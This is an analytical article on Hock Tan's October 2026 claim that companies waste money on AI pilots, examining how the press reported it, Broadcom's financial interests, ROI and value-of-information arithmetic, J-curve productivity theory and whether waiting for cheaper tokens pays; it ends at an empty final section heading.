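# Hock Tan's October 2026 claim that companies are "wasting money" on AI experimentation

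## What Hock Tan said in Singapore

On 12 October 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of the American chip and software company Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that most companies find no return on what they spend on artificial intelligence (AI). He said people in these companies were "wasting money, spending tokens" trying to understand the technology. He compared them to a child who spends $10 at an arcade in ten minutes and learns nothing.

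Hock Tan spoke at the first Asia Future Forward Conference, held by the Singaporean bank DBS, on a panel with Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel. DBS's event page, *Navigating Asia's Momentum*, lists speakers from technology and finance, including the chief executives of TikTok and the asset manager Franklin Templeton. The moderator was DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, whose bank expected AI to bring in more than S$1 billion in 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore. *'Wasting money, spending tokens'* (Tan and Tan, 2026), in Singapore's Business Times, reported that the panel discussed where the next trillion dollars of investment in AI would come from. The companies that buy AI were one part of a broader argument about chips, capital and investors.

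Hock Tan built Broadcom largely by buying other companies. *‘Diamonds and Turds’*, The Information's profile of him, credits "megadeals" and unsentimental management with turning a sleepy business into a trillion-dollar one. Broadcom profits from the AI boom mostly by selling hardware. It supplies network processors, which move data between the machines in a data centre, and custom accelerators, chips designed with one customer to run that customer's AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one such customer. Broadcom also sells software to ordinary businesses, the kind of company Hock Tan was criticising. Its purchase of VMware, whose programs let one physical server do the work of several, made it what CIO Dive called a heavyweight in that market.

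### Tokens, pilots and returns

AI models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Providers usually bill business use by the token, so the bill grows with every question an employee asks. It can grow very quickly with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, because the model reads and writes more text at each step.

A company that is unsure whether a tool will help often runs a pilot, a limited trial, before deciding whether to use the tool widely. Scaling means moving the tool from the trial into regular use across a department or the whole company.

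Return on investment, or ROI, is the gain from a spending decision minus its cost, divided by the cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) / cost

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a pilot, counting tokens, licences and staff time. If the pilot saves $130,000 elsewhere, the ROI is 30%. If it saves $60,000, the ROI is −40%. If nobody measured the savings, the ROI is unknown, not zero.

ROI measures the return on a single decision. The usual measure for a whole company is EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), a standard measure of operating profit. A pilot can have an excellent ROI and still be far too small to noticeably affect EBIT, so a manager can truthfully report a positive ROI and no effect on EBIT.

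### His remarks about buyers

Tan and Tan give the fullest account of what Hock Tan said about buyers. He began by conceding that companies have adopted AI in some form, but said their uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, were still "subtle" and did not necessarily raise productivity. "Most companies out there cannot find any return on investment," he said, and people were spending tokens just "trying to understand" AI. He ended by comparing "what's happening in enterprises today" to a child at an arcade whose parents hand over $10 and who has nothing to show for it ten minutes later.

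Each of these statements is stronger than the one before. A subtle use may still be worth paying for if the price is low. Uses that do not "necessarily" raise productivity may still raise it in some firms. Productivity can also rise without producing a return. An employee who drafts a letter in half the time is more productive, but the employer earns a return only if the time saved is worth more than the tool costs.

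"Cannot find" is ambiguous too. It could mean that companies measured their returns and got zero or less, which would be bad news about the technology as companies now use it. It could mean that returns exist but companies have no good way of measuring them, which would mostly be an accounting problem. Or it could mean that companies haven't yet found a profitable use, which is how Tan and Tan summarised the point in their opening sentence.

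Put together, the remarks contain three claims:

- Most companies get no return on AI.
- They learn nothing from trying it.
- The money is therefore wasted.

The claim about returns depends on a count of companies, but Hock Tan did not say whether "most" meant most large firms or most firms of any size, or how long a company should have been using AI before it is expected to show a return. Either choice could easily change the result.

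The claim about learning rests entirely on the arcade comparison. Learning is separate from returns, because a pilot can lose money and still teach a company which tasks AI does badly, or save money without anyone understanding why. The comparison also lacks the word "most", so taken literally it covers enterprises in general, which is surely more than Tan meant.

Hock Tan's conclusion that companies are wasting money depends on both of his other claims. He says companies spend the tokens to understand AI. If they do come to understand it, they have got something for their money, even when the pilot itself earned nothing. The money is wasted only if they get neither a return nor that understanding. His argument therefore depends heavily on the arcade comparison.

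In the reports, he cites no data for any of this, such as a survey or a count of companies, and names no customer. He offered the claim as an observation about how businesses behave. Fortune's newsletter itself added the McKinsey survey that appears beside his remarks.

### How the reports differ

The arcade remark has at least two versions. In Tan and Tan's, the parents give the child "$10". In the other, they give "$10 of tokens", and the child goes to a "video arcade". Nusca (2026) quotes the second version in *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)*, in Fortune's newsletter, and Deutscher (2026) quotes it in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, on the technology news site SiliconANGLE. It probably comes from Bloomberg, since Deutscher links to Bloomberg's report of the panel and Fortune's longer article credits Bloomberg for other quotations.

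The extra words make the comparison a pun on arcade tokens and AI tokens. They also narrow it a little, since a plain $10 could stand for what companies spend on subscriptions, consultants and staff time as well as on tokens. The difference matters little for the claim, because the child learns nothing in either version.

More importantly, the two articles paraphrase Hock Tan differently. *'They are in a casino'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Fortune's longer article, has him criticising companies for experimenting with AI "instead of figuring out where using it generates returns". On this account the experiments distract from the search for returns, and a company could fix the problem by picking its uses more carefully before it spends. In the Business Times version, companies spend tokens because they are trying to understand AI, so the experiments are themselves the search, and it is going badly.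 The words that Tan and Tan quote directly fit the Business Times version better. The phrase "AI experimentation" is also Osmonbekov's, as her article puts only "wasting money" in quotation marks.

Deutscher introduced the arcade remark in yet another way, paraphrasing Hock Tan as noting that pilot projects bring in a sizable portion of the revenue AI labs earn from businesses. That could be true even if most pilots were well worth the money. The paraphrase also makes the target more specific, because a pilot normally has a purpose and ends in a decision, whereas "trying to understand" AI could describe an office where everyone has an account but there is no plan for using it.

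李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, published by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, gives a milder version. Drawing on Bloomberg and CNBC, it says that quite a few companies were still experimenting and had not turned their purchases into real productivity gains. "Quite a few" is much easier to defend than "most". The sentence saying that most companies "cannot find any return on investment" comes from Tan and Tan; Nusca, Deutscher and 李 do not quote it.

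Editors also disagreed about what the news was. The Business Times built its headline on wasted money, while Fortune's longer article led with investors in a casino. The headline of Nusca's newsletter mentions buyers before investors, but the item underneath has a headline about investors. In Hong Kong, Metro HK ran a story by 李 (2026) headlined *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫*, roughly "AI chip demand stays strong; Broadcom and Intel chiefs both say they see no bubble", which doesn't mention Hock Tan's complaints.

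A recording would settle most of this. MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026), published the next day, mentions a request to Broadcom and DBS for a recording or transcript. DBS's conference page has neither. Without one, it is safest to rely on words that several reporters quote, such as "you haven't learned anything", and to treat the remark about "most companies" as well reported, but by only one outlet.

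### Investors, OpenAI and the supply of capital

The rest of Hock Tan's argument was about investors who fund the AI boom before it is profitable. "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in," he said, in a quotation Osmonbekov took from Bloomberg. He said they set "very extreme expectations" and then discover that they might as well be in a casino.

In a second version of this remark, which MarketWatch attributes to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Tan compared investors who sell shares because of short-term data, such as OpenAI's latest sales figures, to gamblers. That is closer to a complaint about people who lose their nerve than to the warning Bloomberg reported, which was about people who expect too much of AI.

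Hock Tan used OpenAI as his main example of how little can be learned from a sales figure. At the end of September its annualised revenue was reportedly $50 billion, which means sales of roughly $4.2 billion a month projected over a year. Osmonbekov reports that Hock Tan accepted this pointed to a viable business but said it did not guarantee a profit. OpenAI was "still losing money because they're spending a lot on training", meaning on building new models rather than running finished ones for customers. It expects to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, about half its annualised revenue in September. To him, the revenue so far showed only "a lot of potential revenue growth".

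A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, can already be profitable on some measures if its costs differ from OpenAI's. Deutscher paired his comment with a Financial Times report that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was on track for a second consecutive quarter of positive adjusted operating income, and that its gross margin exceeded 80% before training costs and the share of revenue that goes to sales partners. Losses from training thus reflect OpenAI's current spending and don't necessarily apply to other labs.

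A lab that spends more than it earns needs outside capital, and Hock Tan thought capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the industry, bigger than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. He reasoned that physical shortages ease once factories and power plants catch up, according to *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thought the memory shortage might be over in a year and the shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, might ease in 2028 or 2029. He expected electricity supply to improve as new infrastructure came into use. Lip-Bu Tan agreed about capital, and added that in the longer run people would want to see a return.

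Hock Tan still expected demand for computing to exceed what the industry could supply until 2029 or even 2030. Lip-Bu Tan expected no marked slowdown in the next two or three years.

### Why the buyers matter to his argument

The claim that most buyers get nothing from AI is compatible with the claim that demand for it will outrun supply for years. A company pays a lab for tokens. The lab, directly or through a cloud provider, pays for computing, and part of that money goes to Broadcom for chips. The lab books its revenue whether or not the customer gained anything from the tokens, and investors and lenders cover whatever the lab cannot pay out of revenue. Demand for chips can therefore grow for a while on experiments and borrowed money, even if customers get very little return.

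Hock Tan did not expect that to last. He called the hardware makers sellers of "picks and shovels", after the merchants who supplied miners in a gold rush, and said of the boom that "if there're only picks and shovels, this phenomenon will not sustain". According to Tan and Tan, he thought frontier models that "create a lot of value" would sustain it. He expected the labs to capture much of that value, partly by selling directly to customers who now buy from software companies.

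But a model creates value in this sense only when someone uses it for something worth more than it costs. Deutscher reported that Tan told the labs to find more customers who can earn a return on what they spend to run AI models. 李 of Wallstreetcn reported the same advice more bluntly, writing that Tan said the labs could not live on experimental spending for long. The labs are in the same position as the arcade, where a child with $10 is a good customer for ten minutes but can keep playing only if the parents hand over another $10.

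On this reading, the complaint about buyers describes a stage that companies have to get past if the boom is to continue. Hock Tan spoke of what was happening in enterprises "today", and the reports do not show him saying that the returns will never come or giving a date by which they must. He forecast that computing would be scarce until 2029 or 2030 but, according to 李, warned that demand could slow considerably if companies took up advanced models more slowly than expected or if the models stopped improving.

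## What a chip supplier's word is worth as evidence

Hock Tan gave no figures in Singapore, so his claim about the companies that buy AI rests on his word. How much weight it deserves depends on what he can know and what he stands to gain or lose by saying it. Broadcom sells both to the labs that make AI models and to the businesses that might use them, so he has an unusually wide view of the market and a financial interest in several parts of it.

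### What Broadcom can see

Broadcom makes custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, for six customers. On an earnings call on 2 September 2026, Hock Tan went through the plans of four of them: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, he believes this small group accounts for "the vast majority of compute demand for AI workloads today". Few outsiders can know as much about the labs' demand for computing, or about when their data centres will be ready.

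However, none of those customers is an ordinary business trying out a chatbot. Anthropic can tell Broadcom how many chips it needs, and Anthropic knows how many tokens a bank bought last month. But the bank would have to check its own accounts to see whether it saved any money. Chip orders are therefore two steps away from the profits Hock Tan was talking about.

VMware brings Broadcom much closer to the buyers. By September 2025, more than 90% of its 10,000 largest accounts had adopted VMware Cloud Foundation, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The product lets a company run a private cloud, a pool of computing reserved for its own use. Broadcom's salespeople can talk to thousands of IT departments, and Hock Tan may well have formed his impression from those conversations. But IT departments often see the AI bill more clearly than the benefit, which tends to appear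 in sales, legal or customer service.

VMware's software wouldn't show whether companies are wasting money on AI either. In August 2026 the company announced VMware Private AI Cloud, a version of the product for running AI models. Broadcom (2026) lists token monitoring, tracking of graphics processors and a dashboard of AI metrics among the product's features. A customer could use them to find out which department uses the most tokens. To calculate a return, it would also need to know what the department's work was worth, which none of these tools measures.

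Hock Tan also has first-hand knowledge of using AI, because Broadcom uses it. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, he described how a very senior engineer used AI to produce an application design in one week. He said this used to take three months and ten engineers earning $300,000 a year. CEOInterviews' *Hock Tan on AI productivity* quotes him as saying, "The return on investment is still pretty compelling."

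The arithmetic supports him, since ten engineers cost $750,000 over three months, while a week of the senior engineer's time costs less than $20,000 even at $1 million a year. Broadcom would come out ahead unless the AI bill for that one design exceeded about $730,000. He may have been giving a rough illustration rather than a measured case, and well-paid software engineers are a favourable example. Still, by his own account, the one company whose books he can inspect is getting a return. Most companies could still be getting none, but his account is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the arcade comparison, in which enterprises in general learn nothing.

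### Broadcom's stake in AI chips

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter to 2 August 2026. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion of that, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Osmonbekov put the company's AI chip revenue since late 2023 at about $68 billion, so roughly a quarter of it came in the latest quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) quotes Hock Tan as confident that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI chips over the next two years.

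Much of that depends on two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which need outside funding to pay for it. The industry measures large computing projects by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts. On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up about 30 gigawatts of planned computing for 2027 and 2028, including about 21 for those two customers. Hock Tan accepted the total but warned that not all of it would necessarily be running by then.

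In June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing for the two labs by the end of 2028. The first deal, worth $35 billion, covers one gigawatt for Anthropic. Outside investors put up the capital, but Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's residual value, which means it would cover some of the loss if the equipment is later worth less than expected.

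An analyst on the call, citing Broadcom's quarterly filing, put the company's maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, and the chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the figure still held. That is more than the $24.0 billion in cash Broadcom had at the end of the quarter. Thuener regards such guarantees as low risk, partly because she expects the labs to become strongly profitable. By October, Broadcom was also in preliminary talks about $50 billion of debt to pay for OpenAI's custom chips, according to 郑.

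Hock Tan defended the arrangement to analysts by comparing the two labs to geniuses in "outer Mongolia" who need help to get to college. He said each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion of revenue a year, which he called "a hell of a business model". At that rate, 20 gigawatts would bring in $600 billion a year, twelve times OpenAI's annualised revenue in September. Businesses are unlikely to keep buying the labs' tokens if they get nothing from them, so the forecast he used to defend the financing depends on many of the buyers he criticised in October finding a return, or on others taking their place.

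### Whether he spoke against his own interest

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that damages the person making it, since people seldom invent such things. Hock Tan's complaint about buyers looks like such a statement. If companies stop paying for tokens that do nothing for them, the labs earn less and order fewer chips. The chips already installed may lose value, and Broadcom may have to pay out on its guarantees. A chief executive who only wanted to raise his company's share price would have avoided the subject.

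The remark probably hurt his interests less than this suggests, because he also forecast that computing would stay scarce until 2029 or 2030. A company worried about having guaranteed part of its customers' equipment would also have good reason to tell them, as he told the labs, to find buyers who will still be paying in three years.

Broadcom also owns VMware, which sells a way to use AI without paying an outside provider for every token. When Broadcom announced Private AI Cloud six weeks before the Singapore panel, it named "token economics" as one of three main causes of high AI costs, along with hardware and operational complexity. In a companion release by Broadcom (2026), an executive of the chipmaker AMD, a partner in the project, promised customers "predictable economics and no per-token pricing". ITPro's *VMware targets 'three core AI cost drivers'* placed the launch in the context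 of growing concern among businesses about AI costs.

Broadcom was already making this pitch a year earlier, at VMware's 2025 conference. It suggested that renting AI from cloud providers would raise companies' bills further as they experimented with it, according to a summary in Briefly's *Broadcom calls for tech to go back where it belongs*. Tan's complaint about "wasting money, spending tokens" is very close to that, and a listener who accepted it might well look for a cheaper place to run experiments.

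Running the models privately, though, affects how a company pays for AI more than what it gets from it. Once the company has bought the servers and software, an extra experiment costs little until the servers reach capacity. But private computing doesn't make a useless experiment useful, and idle servers cost money too. Hock Tan's complaint in Singapore was mainly that companies get nothing from AI, which is a poor argument for buying a private AI cloud. Tan and Tan do not report him recommending VMware or private computing as a remedy.

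Broadcom's revenue also makes it unlikely that Tan's claim was a sales pitch for VMware. Infrastructure software, which includes VMware, brought in $8.75 billion in the August quarter, or 30% of revenue, and Broadcom does not report how much of that is related to AI. The company expected software revenue to stay at about $8.7 billion in the next quarter while AI chip revenue rose by $5 billion. Scaring companies away from the AI labs to sell them VMware would risk the larger, faster-growing business to help the smaller one.

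So Tan probably meant what he said, but being sincere doesn't mean he knows it's true. His word is decent evidence that a well-connected supplier sees many companies struggling to profit from AI. It is poor evidence that most companies are struggling, and poorer still that they learn nothing, because he couldn't tell that from chip orders or token counts.

### His earlier statements

For years Hock Tan told businesses where to run AI and assumed they would want to run it. At VMware's 2024 conference, he saw the future of corporate IT and AI "on premises", meaning on a company's own equipment, according to Kinney's *Broadcom CEO*. A year later he told customers to "stay on-premise" rather than rush to the public cloud, the shared computing that firms such as Amazon rent out, as CRN's *Broadcom CEO At VMware Explore* (2025) reported. On the September 2025 earnings call he presented VMware Cloud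 Foundation as a real alternative to the public cloud for every kind of work, including AI, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

Tan sounded more enthusiastic on his 2026 earnings calls, but mostly about other customers. In June he called demand for Broadcom's AI chips "simply insatiable", according to MarketBeat, and that demand came overwhelmingly from the labs and the largest technology companies. In September he told analysts that "enterprise consumption of AI" was opening a new opportunity for Broadcom's software business, but a company can pay for many tokens without earning anything from them. Neither statement contradicts what he said in October.

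The June remark about engineers comes closest to a contradiction, since it was directly about returns. But it described what AI can do for a skilled engineer, whereas in October he described what most companies manage to do with it. His view of the technology doesn't seem to have changed much in those four months. The October remarks were new in discussing the buyers' results, and he made them to financiers rather than to VMware customers or analysts who follow Broadcom's shares.

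### How others responded

Lip-Bu Tan, sitting beside Hock Tan, came closest to agreeing with him. He said investors increasingly wanted to see "real impact" from AI, and that people needed to see ROI in the long run. According to *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告* (龙, 2026, Wallstreetcn), he thought longer-term growth would depend on whether companies could put AI to work, become more efficient and show a measurable economic gain. That doesn't establish how many companies already see such a gain. He also pointed to Chinese models whose tokens cost less and which are "good enough" for some uses. Cheaper tokens would improve a buyer's return even if the work stayed the same, but would hurt investors who had backed the most expensive systems.

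In the best-known reply, Elon Musk reposted the casino remark on X, his social network, with the words "No crying in the casino." He was joking about investors who complain about their losses, not about companies that buy tokens.

Chip shares fell on the day of the panel. 郑 lists drops of 1.88% for Broadcom, 1.29% for Nvidia, 4.15% for the chip designer Arm and 5.97% for the memory maker SanDisk. 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"* on the South Korean site iNews24, reports that Intel lost 3.2% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks the industry's American-listed shares, lost 2.7%.

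Both chief executives had also warned that capital might run short, which threatens chip sales more directly than the complaint about buyers does, so the falls should not be put down to that complaint. Investors were already nervous. Osmonbekov notes that on 9 October the data centre company Firmus had withdrawn its stock market listing after weak demand for its shares. *The market has spoken* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that on the day of the panel, DBS's chief executive told Bloomberg Television that markets were repricing the risks of AI financing. Her bank had originated about $20 billion of AI deals that year. 박 attributes the falls to profit-taking and worry about AI investment.

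The pattern of share price falls doesn't fit the remark about buyers especially well either. Broadcom fell by less than the index, while several memory makers fell by much more. Their larger falls may be related to Hock Tan's comment that the memory shortage might soon ease and Lip-Bu Tan's comment that growth in memory might slow before growth in other chips.

Two weeks later, on 26 October, Lim (2026) opened a Business Times analysis, *AI spending needs real productivity gains to sustain boom*, with the arcade comparison, writing that it "summed up the recent investor uncertainty" about the boom. The analysts Lim consulted thought the boom would last only if AI had workable uses and tangibly improved productivity, a condition much like Lip-Bu Tan's. The comparison can capture investors' mood without accurately measuring how many companies are wasting money.

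None of these reports quotes a reply from an AI lab or a company that buys AI. Either could have tested the claim better than another chip executive. A lab could have disclosed how many business customers renew or expand their contracts after a pilot, and a buyer could have shown what it spent and saved.

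## When spending on experiments is wasteful

If a company published figures showing that it had spent more on AI than it saved, that would not prove it wasted the money. Companies often pay for things that may come to nothing, such as drug trials and test wells, because the results are worth knowing. Whether spending with no return was wasteful depends on what the company could reasonably expect when it spent the money and on what it learned.

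### The value of information

Economists define the value of information as the value of the best decision a company can make with the information, minus the value of the best decision it could make without it. By this measure, information that could not change any decision is worth nothing.

A hypothetical company has 20 ideas for using AI. One of them works, but nobody knows which. Introducing any idea across the company costs $1 million, and the good one brings in $6 million, a net gain of $5 million. If the company introduces all 20, it spends $20 million to earn $6 million. If it picks one at random, it spends $1 million for a 1 in 20 chance of $6 million, which is worth $300,000 on average. Without more information, its best decision is to introduce none of the ideas.

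If the company first tests each idea in a pilot that costs $100,000, the 20 pilots cost $2 million. Nineteen fail, and the company introduces the one idea that works. The information is worth $5 million, so the programme gains $3 million even though 95% of the pilots fail.

Each pilot cost $100,000 and had a 1 in 20 chance of finding $5 million, so it was worth $250,000 on average. The company would break even at a success rate of 1 in 50. So a high failure rate, including the rates researchers have measured for real AI pilots, is not evidence of waste unless it is compared with the cost of the pilots and the size of the successes.

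The same arithmetic applies to Hock Tan's claim about "most companies". Suppose many companies each run five pilots with these odds. About 77% of them (0.95^5) will have no success at all, yet the average company gains $750,000 because the few successes more than pay for the failures. Most companies would truthfully report no return, even though every one of them was right to try. But the board of a firm that can't afford to lose $500,000 could sensibly refuse the bet.

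The result also depends heavily on a success being worth $5 million. If it is worth only $1.5 million, each pilot is worth $75,000 on average, which is $25,000 less than it costs.

### What a failed pilot can teach

So far the company has learned nothing from its failures except which ideas to drop. Suppose it also learns how to choose and run the next 20 pilots better, so that the success rate rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10. The second round again costs $2 million but produces two successes worth $10 million in total, so the company gains $8 million instead of $3 million. The lessons are therefore worth $5 million, as much as the first round's only success.

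Learning matters most when the first round loses money. If each success is worth $1.5 million, the first round loses $500,000, and a second round at the same odds would lose another $500,000. If learning raises the odds to 1 in 10, the second round gains $1 million, and the two rounds together come out $500,000 ahead. A company should therefore run the first round only if it will learn from it. With his arcade comparison, Hock Tan denies that there is any such gain from learning.

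A doubled success rate is an assumption. Companies probably try their best ideas first, so the second round may start with worse ones, and the people who ran the first round may leave. Some lessons also go out of date. The next model may not misread contracts as the current one does, although keeping contracts in four incompatible systems will still be a problem next year.

To learn from a failed pilot, a company has to record before it starts how long the task takes without AI, what it costs and how often it goes wrong. It also has to decide in advance which results would lead it to scale the tool or drop it. During the pilot, it should record which model it used, what data the model had, the token bill and the hours staff spent, including time checking the output.

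A company also needs to know why an experiment failed, because "no ROI" alone doesn't show what to do next. Suppose a pilot for processing invoices saves no money. If the model misread the invoices, a better model may be worth trying. If the invoices lacked order numbers, no model will help until someone fixes the records. If staff rechecked every invoice by hand, the company may need a different checking procedure. If everything worked but the tokens cost too much, the company can try again when prices fall.

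Software companies offer a real example. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied AI coding tools at 718 firms and found that they raised coding productivity more than output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which engineers check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. A manager who tracked only finished software might conclude that agents do little. Tracking review times as well would show that code review was the problem to fix.

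### The productivity J-curve

Fixing the review process would also cost money, and the cost would appear in the accounts well before any benefit. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) presents a theory of such costs. It applies to general purpose technologies, like electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

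To use a technology like AI well, firms have to train staff, organise data and redesign how they work. They record a new server as an asset in their accounts, but they mostly record training and new processes as running costs, even if the benefits will last for years.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of $10 million, or $100,000 per employee. It takes ten people off their normal work for a year to redesign its processes around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new processes are worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before, but the accounts include only what it sold. The next year everyone returns to normal work, sales reach $11 million, and measured productivity jumps. The accounts now make the firm look somewhat more productive than it is, because they leave out the processes that helped produce the extra sales. On a chart,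 measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the joint work, gives a formula for the error. In words:

true growth = (1 − s) × measured growth + s × (growth of intangible investment − growth of capital)

Growth here means growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Intangible investment is spending on things like training and new processes, and s is its share of output when that spending is counted as part of output. The formula assumes that the stock of intangibles grows as fast as ordinary capital.

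Suppose s is 5%, officially measured productivity grows by 1%, capital grows by 4%, and firms increase their intangible investment by 30%. True growth is then 2.25%, more than double the measured rate. If intangible investment later stops growing while measured productivity grows by 2%, true growth is 1.7%, which is below the measured rate.

Earlier technologies did take a long time to show results. Syverson notes that more than half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, 30 years after alternating current was standardised. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories completely to make good use of electricity, and MIT Sloan says the results took two or three decades to appear in the statistics.

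For computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from stock prices. An earlier study had found that each dollar of a firm's computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of its market value. Investors were presumably also valuing things that came with the computers, such as trained staff and better processes. Using a slightly lower figure of $10, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. Their 2018 working paper had put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Software accounted for most of the gap.

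These estimates assume that investors valued the firms correctly. Overexcited investors would also push up market values, and the method could count that increase as hidden assets. This is a particular problem when applying the method to AI companies at today's share prices.

The theory also cannot refute Hock Tan's claim about learning, because it assumes that firms got something useful for their money. It explains how a company could learn a great deal and still report poor results. But if staff spent $100,000 on tokens and learned nothing, the company has no hidden asset, and recording only a cost is correct.

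### The missing date

Anyone with poor results can claim to be at the bottom of a J-curve. The claim is hard to disprove unless it includes a date by which results should improve, and recent versions often leave the date out. In the Fortune commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects the gains only once companies "stop cost-cutting and start building", but doesn't say when that will happen.

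Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave Yicai a similar account in July 2026. He said some firms had become less productive for now because they had hired people to explore AI and hadn't yet worked out how to use it. He also said most firms barely used AI and perhaps 10% had gained substantially. The first group sounds much like the companies Hock Tan described, but Furman expected them to find profitable uses eventually, without saying when.

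*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) puts most of a company's costs in the first 12 to 18 months and has the value emerge over 24 to 42 months. On that timetable, a company that started in early 2025 had no reason to expect much by October 2026, but one that started in early 2023 should have been seeing results. However, the timetable is a modeling assumption, and the same paper acknowledges that the lag for a major technology can last 20 to 30 years, which few companies could plan around.

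Researchers also use the term "J-curve" loosely. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) applies it to American banks whose relative performance fell before they adopted generative AI and jumped in the quarter when they first mentioned it in regulatory filings. The paper suggests that performance fell because the banks were paying to prepare. But few banks could redesign their work within a quarter, and they may have been more willing to mention AI when business was going well.

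Research on industrial AI offers better support. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports US Census Bureau data showing short-run disruption to production followed by medium-term improvement at most firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also finds a J-shaped relationship between AI adoption and profit margins outside the technology sector, but no clear one within it. According to the same paper, the firms with most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively, in which case a firm with less to gain couldn't expect the same rise.

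Syverson's slides show a stricter way to use the theory. He asked whether hidden investment could explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, and concluded that it could not. The distortion it caused in the figures would have had to change in the right direction at about the right time, but his corrected figures showed an even larger slowdown. A company could hold its AI programme to a similar standard by writing down in advance how large a dip it expects, what it is building in the meantime and when sales or costs should improve.

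Even then, the rise in productivity might disappoint. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, so forecasts based on the history of computers may be too optimistic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. That is consistent with both the early stage of a J-curve and Frey's forecast.

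### The case for waiting

Running an experiment now can be a mistake, even if it is worth its cost, when the same experiment will soon be much cheaper. A company that spends now gives up the option to wait, and that option is worth more the faster prices fall.

AI prices have fallen very fast by some measures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs a company $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year's time.

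The saving from waiting depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. After a year's wait, the $100,000 bill would shrink to about $1,300 at the first rate and $21,000 at the second. Waiting therefore makes most sense for tasks that the best models have only just learned to do, and less for routine work that cheap models already do well.

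Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites declines of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in list prices per token. Adjusted for model capability, they fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline in the last seven months of that period. At 40% a year, the $100,000 bill would still be about $60,000 a year later.

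The two results are compatible because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which may mean switching models repeatedly, while Zhu's index covers models across the market. Before the adjustment for capability, the average list price in his data rose slightly, so a company that always buys a newer and better model shouldn't expect a smaller bill. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, but his data include too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

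Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims also has to connect the model to its records and correct the model's mistakes.

Staff costs considerably reduce the benefit of waiting for cheaper tokens. If $20,000 of a $100,000 pilot goes on tokens and $80,000 on staff, a 13-fold fall in token prices brings the total down to about $81,500. The company saves 18%, even though token prices have fallen 92%. It may save even less if it responds to the lower prices by using more tokens.

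The company has to weigh this saving against what it loses by starting late. Suppose the one success among the 20 pilots earns its $5 million at $1 million a year for five years, until rivals copy it. If the rivals will catch up on the same date anyway, a company that waits a year gives up $1 million. At Epoch AI's rate, waiting saves more than that only if tokens make up over 54% of the cost of the pilots. At Zhu's rate, waiting never saves that much, because even if the whole $2 million went on tokens, the saving would be $800,000.

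Employees find out which of their own tasks AI does badly mostly by using it, so waiting until next year for lower prices also delays that learning. A company can get some of the knowledge elsewhere, by hiring people who learned it at a competitor or buying a tool that others have already tested. But it would still have to learn how well AI works with its own records and procedures.

Companies often don't have to choose between starting now and waiting. A company that runs a small pilot today and scales the tool next year will pay next year's prices for most of its tokens. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a large rollout than for a cheap experiment.

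### When no return does mean waste

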